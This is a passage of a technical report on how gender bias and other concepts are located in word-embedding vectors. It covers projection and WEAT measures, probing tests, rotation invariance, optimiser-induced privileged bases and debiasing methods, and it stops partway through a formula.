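# Locating gender bias and other concepts in the dimensions of word embeddings

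## Word vectors, their dimensions and two meanings of gender bias

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, which is a list of typically 100 to 1,000 numbers. An algorithm learns the numbers from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Programs that rank web pages or classify the sentiment of a review can do arithmetic on vectors but not on spellings.

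The vectors also reflect social patterns. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Vector arithmetic completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The 300 numbers therefore hold information about gender. That information may be concentrated in a few numbers, which someone could then name, read and edit, or spread across all 300, with each holding only a little. Distinguishing these possibilities requires defining some terms, because the literature uses "dimension", "gender" and "bias" each in more than one sense.

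### Where the numbers come from

The best-known methods for learning such a table are word2vec and GloVe. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of word2vec that works by prediction. A window slides through the text, and the algorithm adjusts the vector of the word in the middle so that it predicts the words around it. Every word has two vectors, one used when it is in the middle and one used when it is a neighbour. The score for a pair of words is the dot product of the middle word's vector and the neighbour's vector, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. Training raises the score of pairs that occur together and lowers the score of pairs made with randomly drawn words (two to five random words per real neighbour on large datasets, five to twenty on small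 ones).

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from counts instead. In a corpus of 6 billion words, the probability of finding "solid" near "ice" was 8.9 times the probability of finding it near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratios pick out the words that distinguish ice from steam, and GloVe's training turns such ratios into differences between vectors. For every pair of words that occur together X times, it tries to make

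w · u + b + c ≈ log X,

where w is the vector of one word, u is the neighbour vector of the other, and b and c are adjustments for how common each word is. The algorithm minimises the squared error over all pairs and gives less weight to pairs with fewer than 100 co-occurrences.

Neither method assigns a topic to any position in the list. The vectors enter the training goal only through dot products, so nobody decides in advance that number 17 will hold gender. (What follows from this when one turns the axes is a matter for the mathematics of the next section.)

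word2vec and GloVe, like the later fastText, which also uses fragments of words, produce static embeddings: one vector per word, whatever the sentence. A language model such as BERT computes a contextual embedding, a fresh vector for each occurrence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gives the example of "dog" in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". A static table has one entry for both. In BERT and two other models of that period, ELMo and GPT-2, the best single fixed vector accounted for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors, on average. A claim about "the gender coordinate of nurse" is therefore clear for GloVe and incomplete for BERT, where one has to add which occurrence and which layer of the model.

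Static embeddings are an old technology, but people still make and use them. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released new GloVe vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes* and listed interpretability among the reasons to keep using static embeddings. Looking for a concept is much easier in a fixed table of vectors than in vectors that change with context.

### Coordinates, directions and projections

Each entry in a vector is a coordinate, so the first coordinate of (3, 4) is 3. The dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. A dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as how closely their directions match, so researchers usually divide it by both lengths to get the cosine similarity. Both vectors here have length 5, the square root of 3² + 4², so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right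 angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Many studies scale all word vectors to length 1 beforehand, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

A direction is a vector of length 1, and a vector's projection on it is how far the vector extends along it. The projection on (1, 0) is the first coordinate, while the projection on (0.6, 0.8) mixes both coordinates. For (2, 1), the projection on (0.6, 0.8) is the dot product, 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2. The part of (2, 1) that lies along the direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). This remainder has a projection of zero on the direction but still has both coordinates. Subtracting a direction is therefore different from deleting a coordinate, though the two are easy to confuse in papers that use "dimension" for both directions and coordinates.

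A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding given directions. In three dimensions, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span all vectors of the form (a, b, 0). Projecting (2, 1, 5) onto that subspace gives (2, 1, 0), and subtracting the projection leaves (0, 0, 5). A subspace need not line up with the coordinate axes. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span a subspace whose vectors can have nonzero values in all three coordinates.

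### Words gendered by meaning and words gendered by company

In this report, definitional words are words like "mother", which is female by definition. Stereotyped words are words like "nurse", which is not female by definition but appears mostly near female words in text. Most people who want to remove bias want to change the stereotyped words and leave the definitional words alone.

The embedding does not cleanly separate words that are gendered by definition from words that carry gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words of each kind and took the 100 most frequent suggestions for each. The definitional words included "waitress" and "menswear", and the stereotyped ones included "sewing" and "football". They then sorted every word by whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". This rule matched the crowd on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of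 the stereotyped ones. A measurement of gender in a word's vector may therefore reflect either kind, so it matters which words a study used.

### Direct and associative bias

Suppose someone has a gender direction, the direction that best separates male from female words. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated one from ten pairs such as she–he. The direct bias of a neutral word is then the size of its projection on that direction, and the direct bias of an embedding is the average over a list of neutral words:

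direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)| over the neutral words w,

with g for the gender direction. (The original formula also has an exponent that sets how strictly to count small projections; the version here has it at 1.) Let g be (0.6, 0.8), with female words on the positive side, and let "nurse" be (0, 1), "engineer" (−1, 0) and "geologist" (0.8, −0.6). The projections are 0.8, −0.6 and 0. Dropping the signs and averaging gives about 0.47.

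Real values are far smaller. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured 0.08 for 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding and took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. For comparison, vectors pointing in uniformly random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046. The average for occupations is clearly higher, but not by a large factor, and an average of absolute values doesn't show which words are responsible.

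The same group recognised that projection also misses bias in the similarities among supposedly neutral words. Even if every gendered word were deleted from the table, "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football".

To measure bias through similarities between groups of words, or associative bias, most studies use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on a psychological test that times how fast people pair up concepts. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, say male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, say career and family words. Each target word w gets a score

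s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B,

and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

In a hypothetical example, "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, so its score is 0.10. "Paul" scores 0.02, "Amy" 0.00 and "Joan" −0.08. The male average is 0.06 and the female average is −0.04, a difference of 0.10. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.064, gives a d of 1.56. When the groups are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.

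Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on GloVe vectors with eight male and eight female names and found an effect size of 1.81 for career and family. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they compared it with the gaps from other ways of splitting the 16 names into two equal groups, and obtained a p-value below 0.001. The matching experiment on 38,797 people had found an effect size of 0.72. The two effect sizes are not comparable, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words rather than people.

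Another reason to read d carefully is that it measures only the difference between the groups, not whether either group is closer to career or to family. Adding 0.2 to all four scores in the example puts every name, including "Joan", closer to career than to family, but leaves d at 1.56. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution with the test, citing a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

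Removing direct bias from a word embedding can leave associative bias in place. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, measured both in GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They took the differences between paired words like "he" and "she", found the direction along which these differences vary most, and removed that direction from every vector. Direct bias fell to nearly zero in all three embeddings. Associative bias, measured by WEAT, rose and fell slowly and erratically as they removed further directions. The drop in direct bias is close to a mathematical consequence of the method, since direct bias measures the projection on the direction that was removed. The WEAT result is more informative because it shows that "we removed the bias" is ambiguous unless one specifies which bias.

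Most of these studies treat gender as having two values, as their word lists show. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who say they study female–male bias, use she–he pairs, as does a 2026 study. Caliskan and colleagues use eight male and eight female names. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) mentions one extension, by Manzini and colleagues, that allows for non-binary gender by replacing pairs with larger sets. A direction made from pairs has only two ends, so a word's position near the middle doesn't show whether it is irrelevant to gender, equally tied to men and women, or about people who are neither. Carlson and colleagues' comparison with the new vocabulary shows that the 2014 GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire have no entry for "nonbinary", so they can't be used to locate that word.

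### What counts as finding a concept in a few numbers

Researchers usually look for a concept in word vectors with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from the vectors alone. For gender, they might train the probe on the vectors of a few hundred words labeled "female" or "male", then test it on words outside the training set. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the results, and predicts "female" if the sum exceeds a threshold, so its weights define a direction in the vector space.

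A probe's high score has to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the ways a probe can mislead. A probe can predict a good deal even from the vectors of a randomised model. A flexible probe can also memorise its training words, so Hewitt and Liang proposed retraining it on random labels and measuring the gap between its scores on the real and random labels. This gap tends to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones. If 86% of the examples share one label, a probe with 93% accuracy is only 7 percentage points better than always guessing that label.

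Even a sound probe result settles only one of three questions that papers often conflate: whether the concept can be read from a few numbers, whether it is absent from all the others, and whether a system that works with the vectors uses those few numbers.

The last of these needs an experiment on the system itself. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran one on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, subtracted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing. After they erased that information, word prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy dropped by about one point. Erasing coarse parts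 of speech cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

The erasing method was imprecise and could remove other information along with its target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found two newer methods more precise. The imprecision mainly casts doubt on the large drops, which the loss of other information may have caused. It does little to undermine the result for phrase boundaries, which the probe could detect but whose removal did almost no harm.

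The other two questions are about the vectors alone, and each has its own test. The sufficiency test trains a probe on only a few chosen coordinates. If that probe predicts the concept about as well as one trained on the full vector, those coordinates are sufficient. The necessity test deletes the chosen coordinates and trains a new probe on the rest. If the new probe does no better than chance, the deleted coordinates are necessary. A concept is localised when some small set of coordinates passes both tests. It is distributed when a probe can still predict it after any small set of coordinates is removed.

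An invented table shows how passing one test can mislead:

| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| father | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| king | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Coordinate 1 sorts the words perfectly, so it passes the sufficiency test. It fails the necessity test because coordinate 2 sorts them just as well after coordinate 1 is removed. Only coordinates 1 and 2 together pass both tests. Someone who ran only the sufficiency test would have identified coordinate 1 as the gender coordinate and deleted it, but gender would still be fully readable from coordinate 2.

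At the other extreme, each of 300 coordinates might predict a word's gender correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five coordinates would be right about 59% of the time. A majority vote of all 300 would be right about 96% of the time, and removing any five would leave the accuracy at about 96%. The vector would clearly encode gender, but no small set of coordinates would be sufficient or necessary to predict it this accurately.

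The necessity test requires training a new probe on the remaining coordinates. A probe trained on the full vector will do badly when the coordinates it relied on are removed, but that failure tells us little about what the remaining coordinates hold. Preferably, the test should use more than one kind of probe, since a more flexible probe may find information that a linear one cannot. The results also depend on the words tested. Running both tests on "mother" and "father" locates definitional gender, but locating the stereotype attached to "nurse" requires testing words like "nurse".

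## What the mathematics says about coordinates and directions

The training goal of a word embedding gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. An invented example with two coordinates and four words shows why:

| Word | Original coordinates | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| he | (0.2, 1.1) | (1, 0.5) |
| she | (−1.0, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
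| king | (1.0, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| queen | (−0.2, −1.1) | (−1, −0.5) |

Both original coordinates are positive for the male words and negative for the female words, but neither depends only on gender. In the first coordinate, "he" (0.2) is closer to "queen" (−0.2) than to "king" (1.0).

The gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of "he" on it is 0.2×0.6 + 1.1×0.8 = 1. "King" also gets 1, while "she" and "queen" get −1. The perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), gives 0.5 for the two pronouns and −0.5 for "king" and "queen". The last column of the table uses these two directions as axes, so each word's coordinates there are its two projections.

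Such a change of axes is a rotation (here including mirror reflections). It preserves every length, distance and angle. The dot product of "he" and "she" is 0.2×(−1.0) + 1.1×(−0.5) = −0.75 before the rotation and 1×(−1) + 0.5×0.5 = −0.75 after it.

The sufficiency and necessity tests nevertheless give different results for the two columns. In the original coordinates, either number alone is enough to sort the words by gender, so they can still be sorted if one is deleted. After the rotation, the first number sorts them perfectly and the second is useless, because "he" and "she" both have 0.5 there. The rotation has changed gender from distributed to localised without changing the relations between the words.

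### Why training leaves the axes open

In GloVe's formula, the word vector w and the neighbour vector u appear only in the dot product w · u. If Q is a rotation, then Qw · Qu = w · u. Rotating all the word and neighbour vectors by Q therefore leaves the error for every pair unchanged. The same is true of word2vec, which also uses only dot products.

Pennington and colleagues chose the dot product for GloVe partly to keep the formula from mixing dimensions in undesirable ways. The dot product multiplies each coordinate of one vector only by the matching coordinate of the other, but the total stays the same when both vectors are rotated in the same way. Each published vector is the sum of a word's two vectors, w + u. Rotating both vectors also rotates their sum, so the argument applies to the published vectors too.

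Rotations are not the only changes that leave the training loss the same. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that one can also stretch the word vectors along an axis and shrink the neighbour vectors to compensate. Suppose we double the second rotated coordinate of every word vector and halve it for every neighbour vector. All the dot products between words and neighbours stay the same, but "he" becomes (1, 1) and "king" becomes (1, −1), so their cosine similarity falls from 0.6 to 0. The loss alone therefore doesn't even determine how similar two words are.

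The effect on real embeddings can be large. Carrington and colleagues stretched the 300 axes of a GloVe embedding and raised its correlation with human similarity ratings on one benchmark from 0.371 to 0.560. They tuned the stretches on the benchmark itself, so the gain would probably be smaller on new words. A penalty on the squared size of both tables rules out most such stretches but still allows every rotation.

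*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) concludes from the same kind of argument that interpretation should rest on predictive performance and structural relationships rather than on coordinate values. That is the right default if the loss is all we know about an embedding, but it is too strong as a general rule because other things besides the loss shape the vectors.

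### Why a coordinate is a stronger finding than a direction

Any direction in a 300-dimensional embedding can become a coordinate if we make it the first axis and choose 299 other axes at right angles to it and to each other. Algorithms such as the one in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) search for a rotation that does this for a chosen concept. Saying that coordinate 1 holds gender after rotation therefore means only that there is a gender direction.

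A direction that separates two groups of words can be very easy to find. Suppose someone labels each of 200 words "heads" or "tails" by flipping a coin. A 300-dimensional embedding will almost always contain a direction on which all the "heads" words have positive projections and all the "tails" words have negative ones. This is guaranteed if none of the 200 vectors is a weighted sum of the others. One could then rotate the embedding so that this direction becomes a "heads" coordinate. A gender direction differs from this one because it also works on words that were not used to find it.

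Localisation in the original coordinates is a stronger claim. Specifying a rotation in 300 dimensions takes 44,850 independent numbers, and none of them affects the loss. If gender were nevertheless concentrated in one or two original coordinates, something other than the loss would have to explain it.

Much of the evidence on gender bias cannot be used to test whether individual coordinates encode it, because rotating the embedding doesn't change the results. Direct bias and WEAT scores use only cosines, which stay the same when the word vectors and the gender direction rotate together. A linear probe that uses the full vector can also do equally well on any axes, since its weights can rotate too. Training a classifier on one coordinate, deleting a coordinate, or listing the words with the highest values on a coordinate gives results that do depend on the axes.

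### Measuring how spread out a direction is

The participation ratio measures how many coordinates a direction effectively uses. Square each weight of the direction to get that coordinate's share. The shares add up to 1, because a direction has length 1. Then

participation ratio = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

For (0.6, 0.8) the shares are 0.36 and 0.64. Their squares add up to 0.1296 + 0.4096 = 0.5392, so the ratio is 1/0.5392, or about 1.85. After the rotation the gender direction is (1, 0) and the ratio is 1. A direction with equal weights on k coordinates and zero on the rest has a ratio of k, so in a 300-dimensional embedding the ratio can range from 1 to 300. *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015) traces an equivalent measure to physics research on whether electrons in a disordered material stay in one place or spread out.

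A random direction in 300 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 100, rather than 300, because its weights are uneven. Such a direction can be drawn by taking each weight from a standard normal distribution and rescaling the result to length 1. The average fourth power of a standard normal variable is 3, so after rescaling, the fourth powers of the N weights add up to about 3/N. *The delocalization of eigenvectors of real elliptic matrices* (Benigni, Coste and Dubach, 2026) contains a short proof that N times this sum tends to 3 as N grows. The participation ratio is the reciprocal of the sum, or about N/3.

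Random directions in 300 coordinates mostly score between about 80 and 120, which is the baseline for any claim that a concept is concentrated. A gender direction that scores 95 is therefore no more concentrated than expected by chance. One that scores 40 would be clearly concentrated, but still spread over many more than a few coordinates.

Looking only at the largest weight is riskier. The average share is 1/300, or 0.33%, but the largest share in a random direction is typically around 3%. Ranking the coordinates by their weight on the gender direction will therefore produce a "top gender coordinate" with about nine times the average share even when the axes are arbitrary.

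The ratio describes only one direction, and other directions may also separate male from female words. It also does not account for how much each coordinate varies from word to word, so a small weight on a coordinate that varies widely can matter more than a large weight on one that barely varies.

### What can make the original coordinates special

Limiting the coordinate values is one way to make the axes matter. If every coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, the original vector for "he" is excluded because it has a coordinate of 1.1, but all four rotated word vectors are allowed.

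Sparsity penalties, which push as many numbers as possible towards zero, also depend on the axes. A common one adds up the absolute values of all the coordinates. For the four words the total is 5.6 in the original coordinates and 6.0 after the rotation, so this penalty would favour the original axes, on which gender is spread over both coordinates. Making some axes special doesn't guarantee that they match the concept one is looking for. (The sum of squares is 5 in both cases, which is why penalties on squared values have no effect on the choice.)

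Many neural networks apply a function to each number in a vector separately. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the original "she" into (0, 0) but the rotated "she" into (0, 0.5), so the two versions are no longer equivalent for the layers that follow. GloVe and word2vec don't apply functions to each number separately, but LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, do. This makes the reports of a single gender unit in an LSTM less surprising.

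The last cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss (the gradient) into changes to the vectors. Plain gradient descent changes the vectors in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the starting point rotates the whole training path. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides the step in each coordinate by a running estimate of the gradient's size in that coordinate. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the coordinates to the squaring in that estimate, because squaring each number and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

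In the running example, suppose the first gradient is (0.6, 0.8), exactly along the gender direction. Adam's first step divides each number by its absolute value, which gives (1, 1), ignoring the overall step length. On the rotated axes, the gradient and Adam's step are both (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The two steps point about 8 degrees apart, although the words and the loss are the same.

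Singh tested whether such differences persist by training pairs of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The two copies in a pair initially computed the same function, but their internal weights were rotated relative to each other. With gradient descent, the copies continued to match, apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that should have matched differed by 56%.

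This matters for static embeddings because Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad, which *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) groups with Adam among the optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately. The starting values can also have a small effect. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes that drawing each coordinate from a uniform distribution, as some programs do, is not exactly rotation-invariant. GloVe's training procedure might therefore make its coordinates special, even though its loss gives no reason for them to be.

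### Privileged bases in transformers

The best evidence that an optimiser can single out coordinates comes from transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each piece of text, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation. Its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, but a few of them hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to explain why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. A set of axes is a "privileged basis" if training gives its coordinates some special role.

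Their test uses the kurtosis of a vector's coordinates, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean divided by the square of their average squared deviation. If the axes are arbitrary, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of about 3. When the mean is near zero, the kurtosis is the number of coordinates, N, divided by the participation ratio, so a kurtosis of 3 is the same baseline as a participation ratio of N/3.

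In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors. A high value shows that there is a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the underlying features might be normally distributed.

Elhage and colleagues then ruled out other possible causes. The outliers remained when they replaced the model's normalisation step with one that works identically on any axes. To check whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was about 3. That left Adam as the most likely cause, though they had no direct proof.

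Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the baseline of 3 with Adam and stayed at the baseline with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, which removed the outliers without making the model worse.

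These experiments establish that the optimiser can make coordinates differ in size. It is less clear whether they also differ in meaning. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are by-products of training that correspond to nothing in the text, since the same ones stand out whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus, however, mention early evidence that learned features do line up with them.

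Random rotation, used earlier as a control for kurtosis, can also test more directly whether the original axes of a static embedding have a special connection to gender. Researchers can find the original coordinate that best predicts gender on new words, then repeat the search in many randomly rotated copies of the embedding. If the best coordinate in the copies usually predicts gender just as well, the original axes have no special connection to gender.

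## The gender direction found from pairs of words

The first studies of gender in trained embeddings looked at directions rather than individual coordinates. The simplest way to get a gender direction is to subtract the vector for "she" from the one for "he" and scale the difference to length 1. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, did this with the Google News embedding. They generated the 1,000 word pairs that best matched the he–she difference, and crowd workers rated 21% of them as stereotypes.

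A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for the gender direction, because few words differ only in gender. "Man" is also an exclamation, a verb and a word for people in general, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" cannot. In their main paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Even these pairs reflect different mixtures of meaning and stereotype. Sorting words by whether they lay closer to "Mary" or "John" matched the crowd's judgments on 75% of definitional words and 87% of stereotyped ones, compared with 84% and 75% for "female" and "male".

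### Principal components of the pair differences

The group used principal component analysis (PCA) to find what the ten differences share. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which the sum of their squared projections is largest. Each later component is the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to all earlier components. A component's share of the variance is its sum divided by the total for all components.

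For example, three pair differences of length 1 might be (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their squared projections on (1, 0) sum to 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28, and those on (0, 1) sum to 0.72. The first component is (1, 0), which accounts for 2.28/3 = 76% of the variance.

Textbook PCA would first subtract the average vector, which is a mistake here because that average, (0.87, 0), is what the three pairs have in common. The first component would then be (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead centred each pair separately, for example by subtracting the midpoint of "she" and "he" from both words. This leaves two opposite vectors, each half as long as the difference between the words, which average to zero without losing the shared part. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) proved in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* that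 this procedure is equivalent to PCA on the recentred words.

In the Google News embedding, the first component accounted for the majority of the variance, far more than any other. Because the differences had length 1, the component's share of the variance equals the average squared cosine of the angle between each difference and the component. A share of 50% corresponds to a typical angle of 45 degrees. The differences are therefore strongly aligned but far from parallel. The group used the first component as the gender direction g in their formula for direct bias.

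For comparison, they ran the same analysis on ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. Such vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so each component explains close to a tenth of the variance, from about 13% for the first to about 7% for the last.

### What ten chosen pairs can show

The variance would be somewhat concentrated whatever words were used, because ten differences yield at most ten components, out of 300 possible dimensions, and the first component must account for at least a tenth of the variance. The researchers also chose the pairs for being gendered, so the pairs were likely to have something in common. The result shows that gendered pairs differ in a common direction. Other directions may also encode gender, especially for words that have no partner and so are left out of the analysis.

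Random unit vectors are also a lenient comparison, because real word vectors are not random. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, ran a stricter control on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. They took the subspace spanned by the vector differences of ten word pairs and measured how widely a vocabulary of 100,000 words spread along each direction within it. With gendered pairs, the spread along the leading direction was almost twice that along the next. The spread did not drop markedly when they used pairs of random words, so not just any ten pairs would produce such a dominant direction.

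They also tried pairs of one gendered and one random word, such as "woman" and "chair". The drop was smaller but still clear. Part of the leading direction may therefore reflect what gendered words have in common, such as referring to people, rather than what separates female words from male ones.

Words that weren't used to find the direction provide better evidence that it means something. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers how stereotyped various occupations were and compared the answers with the occupations' projections on the she–he difference. The rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The projections also had a rank correlation of 0.81 between the Google News embedding and a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so two algorithms trained on different text ordered the occupations similarly. These results are good evidence for a gender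 direction but not for a gender coordinate, because rotating the embeddings would not change any of them.

### Neutralise and equalise

After finding the gender direction g, Bolukbasi and colleagues edited the embedding in two steps. The first, called neutralise, subtracts a word's projection on g and scales the remainder to length 1. They applied it to every word except those gendered by definition. They identified 218 of these from dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of 3 million.

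The second step, equalise, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It averages the parts of the two vectors that lie outside g, giving a shared remainder r, and then sets

new vector = r ± √(1 − |r|²) g,

with the plus sign for one word and the minus sign for the other. The two words now differ only along g, by equal amounts in opposite directions.

In the following invented example, the first coordinate is the gender direction and positive values are female:

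| | Original | After neutralise | After equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| grandmother | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.87, 0.3, 0.4) |
| grandfather | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.87, 0.3, 0.4) |
| similarity of babysit and grandmother | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| similarity of babysit and grandfather | −0.36 | 0 | 0.3 |

Neutralising removes gender from "babysit" but leaves it closer to "grandmother", because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in the other two coordinates. Similarly, in the real embedding "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is wider than for other gendered pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this a gender bias specific to "grandmother", so their own method allows for bias outside g. Equalising also erases harmless differences, such as the legal use of "grandfather".

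After both steps, the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

The drop in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence of reduced bias than it seems. The program that generated the analogies scored each pair of words by the cosine between their difference and the she–he difference. Once "she" and "he" are an equalised pair, their difference lies entirely along g. The difference between two neutralised words has no part along g, so a pair like nurse–surgeon now scores zero. The test confirms that the edit worked as designed, but it could not have detected bias outside g, and later studies found a good deal of it there.

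The group's measure of indirect bias rests on the same assumption. It is the fraction of the similarity between two neutral words that disappears when one removes g and rescales both vectors. If g is again the first coordinate and the vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), their similarity is 0.36 before and 0 after, so the measure attributes all of it to gender. In the real embedding, the figure was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and, as one would hope, close to zero (−1%) for "pitcher" and "softball". But the measure counts any similarity outside g as unrelated to gender, so it misses any gender bias that g doesn't capture.

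### Whether a curved subspace does better

Subtracting a projection removes a concept completely only if the concept lies in a flat subspace. If, for example, words were female when their first two coordinates had the same sign and male otherwise, no direction would separate them, but the product of the two coordinates would. Vargas and Cotterell tested whether gender has this kind of structure. They used kernel PCA, which in effect adds many derived features, such as products of coordinates, and looks for principal components among them. A flat subspace of the derived features can be curved in the original space.

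The researchers compared the ordinary method with several kernels, which are different ways of deriving the features. In GloVe, the WEAT effect size for career and family words fell from 1.75 to 1.16 with the ordinary method, to 1.17 with two of the kernels and to 1.44 with a third, the Laplace kernel. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. In word2vec, its accuracy was 97% before any editing, 70% after the ordinary method and about 72% after each of the three kernels. In GloVe, its accuracy was 98% before editing, 76% after the ordinary method, 75% after two of the kernels and 91% after the Laplace kernel.

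Vargas and Cotterell found that the kernels they tried did no better than a linear subspace. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, which is a broader claim than their results support. Guessing would have scored 50% on the balanced word list, so both the linear and kernel edits left a lot of gender information behind. They also caution that another non-linear method might work better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) cites doubts about the PCA method itself as a reason to look for non-linear gender information in a different way.

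### Gender in grammar and gender in society

In Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, including the words for "water" and "map". A direction that separates "mujer" (woman) from "hombre" (man) may therefore mix the gender of people with the gender of nouns. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to separate the two in Spanish and French fastText embeddings.

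They found the direction for the gender of people by applying PCA to pairs like "mujer" and "hombre". Most nouns have no partner of the other gender, so for grammatical gender they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups relative to the spread within each. Trained on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, it predicted the grammatical gender of unseen nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

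The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. They overlap because a word like "mujer" is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical part from the first direction:

semantic direction = p − (p · q) q,

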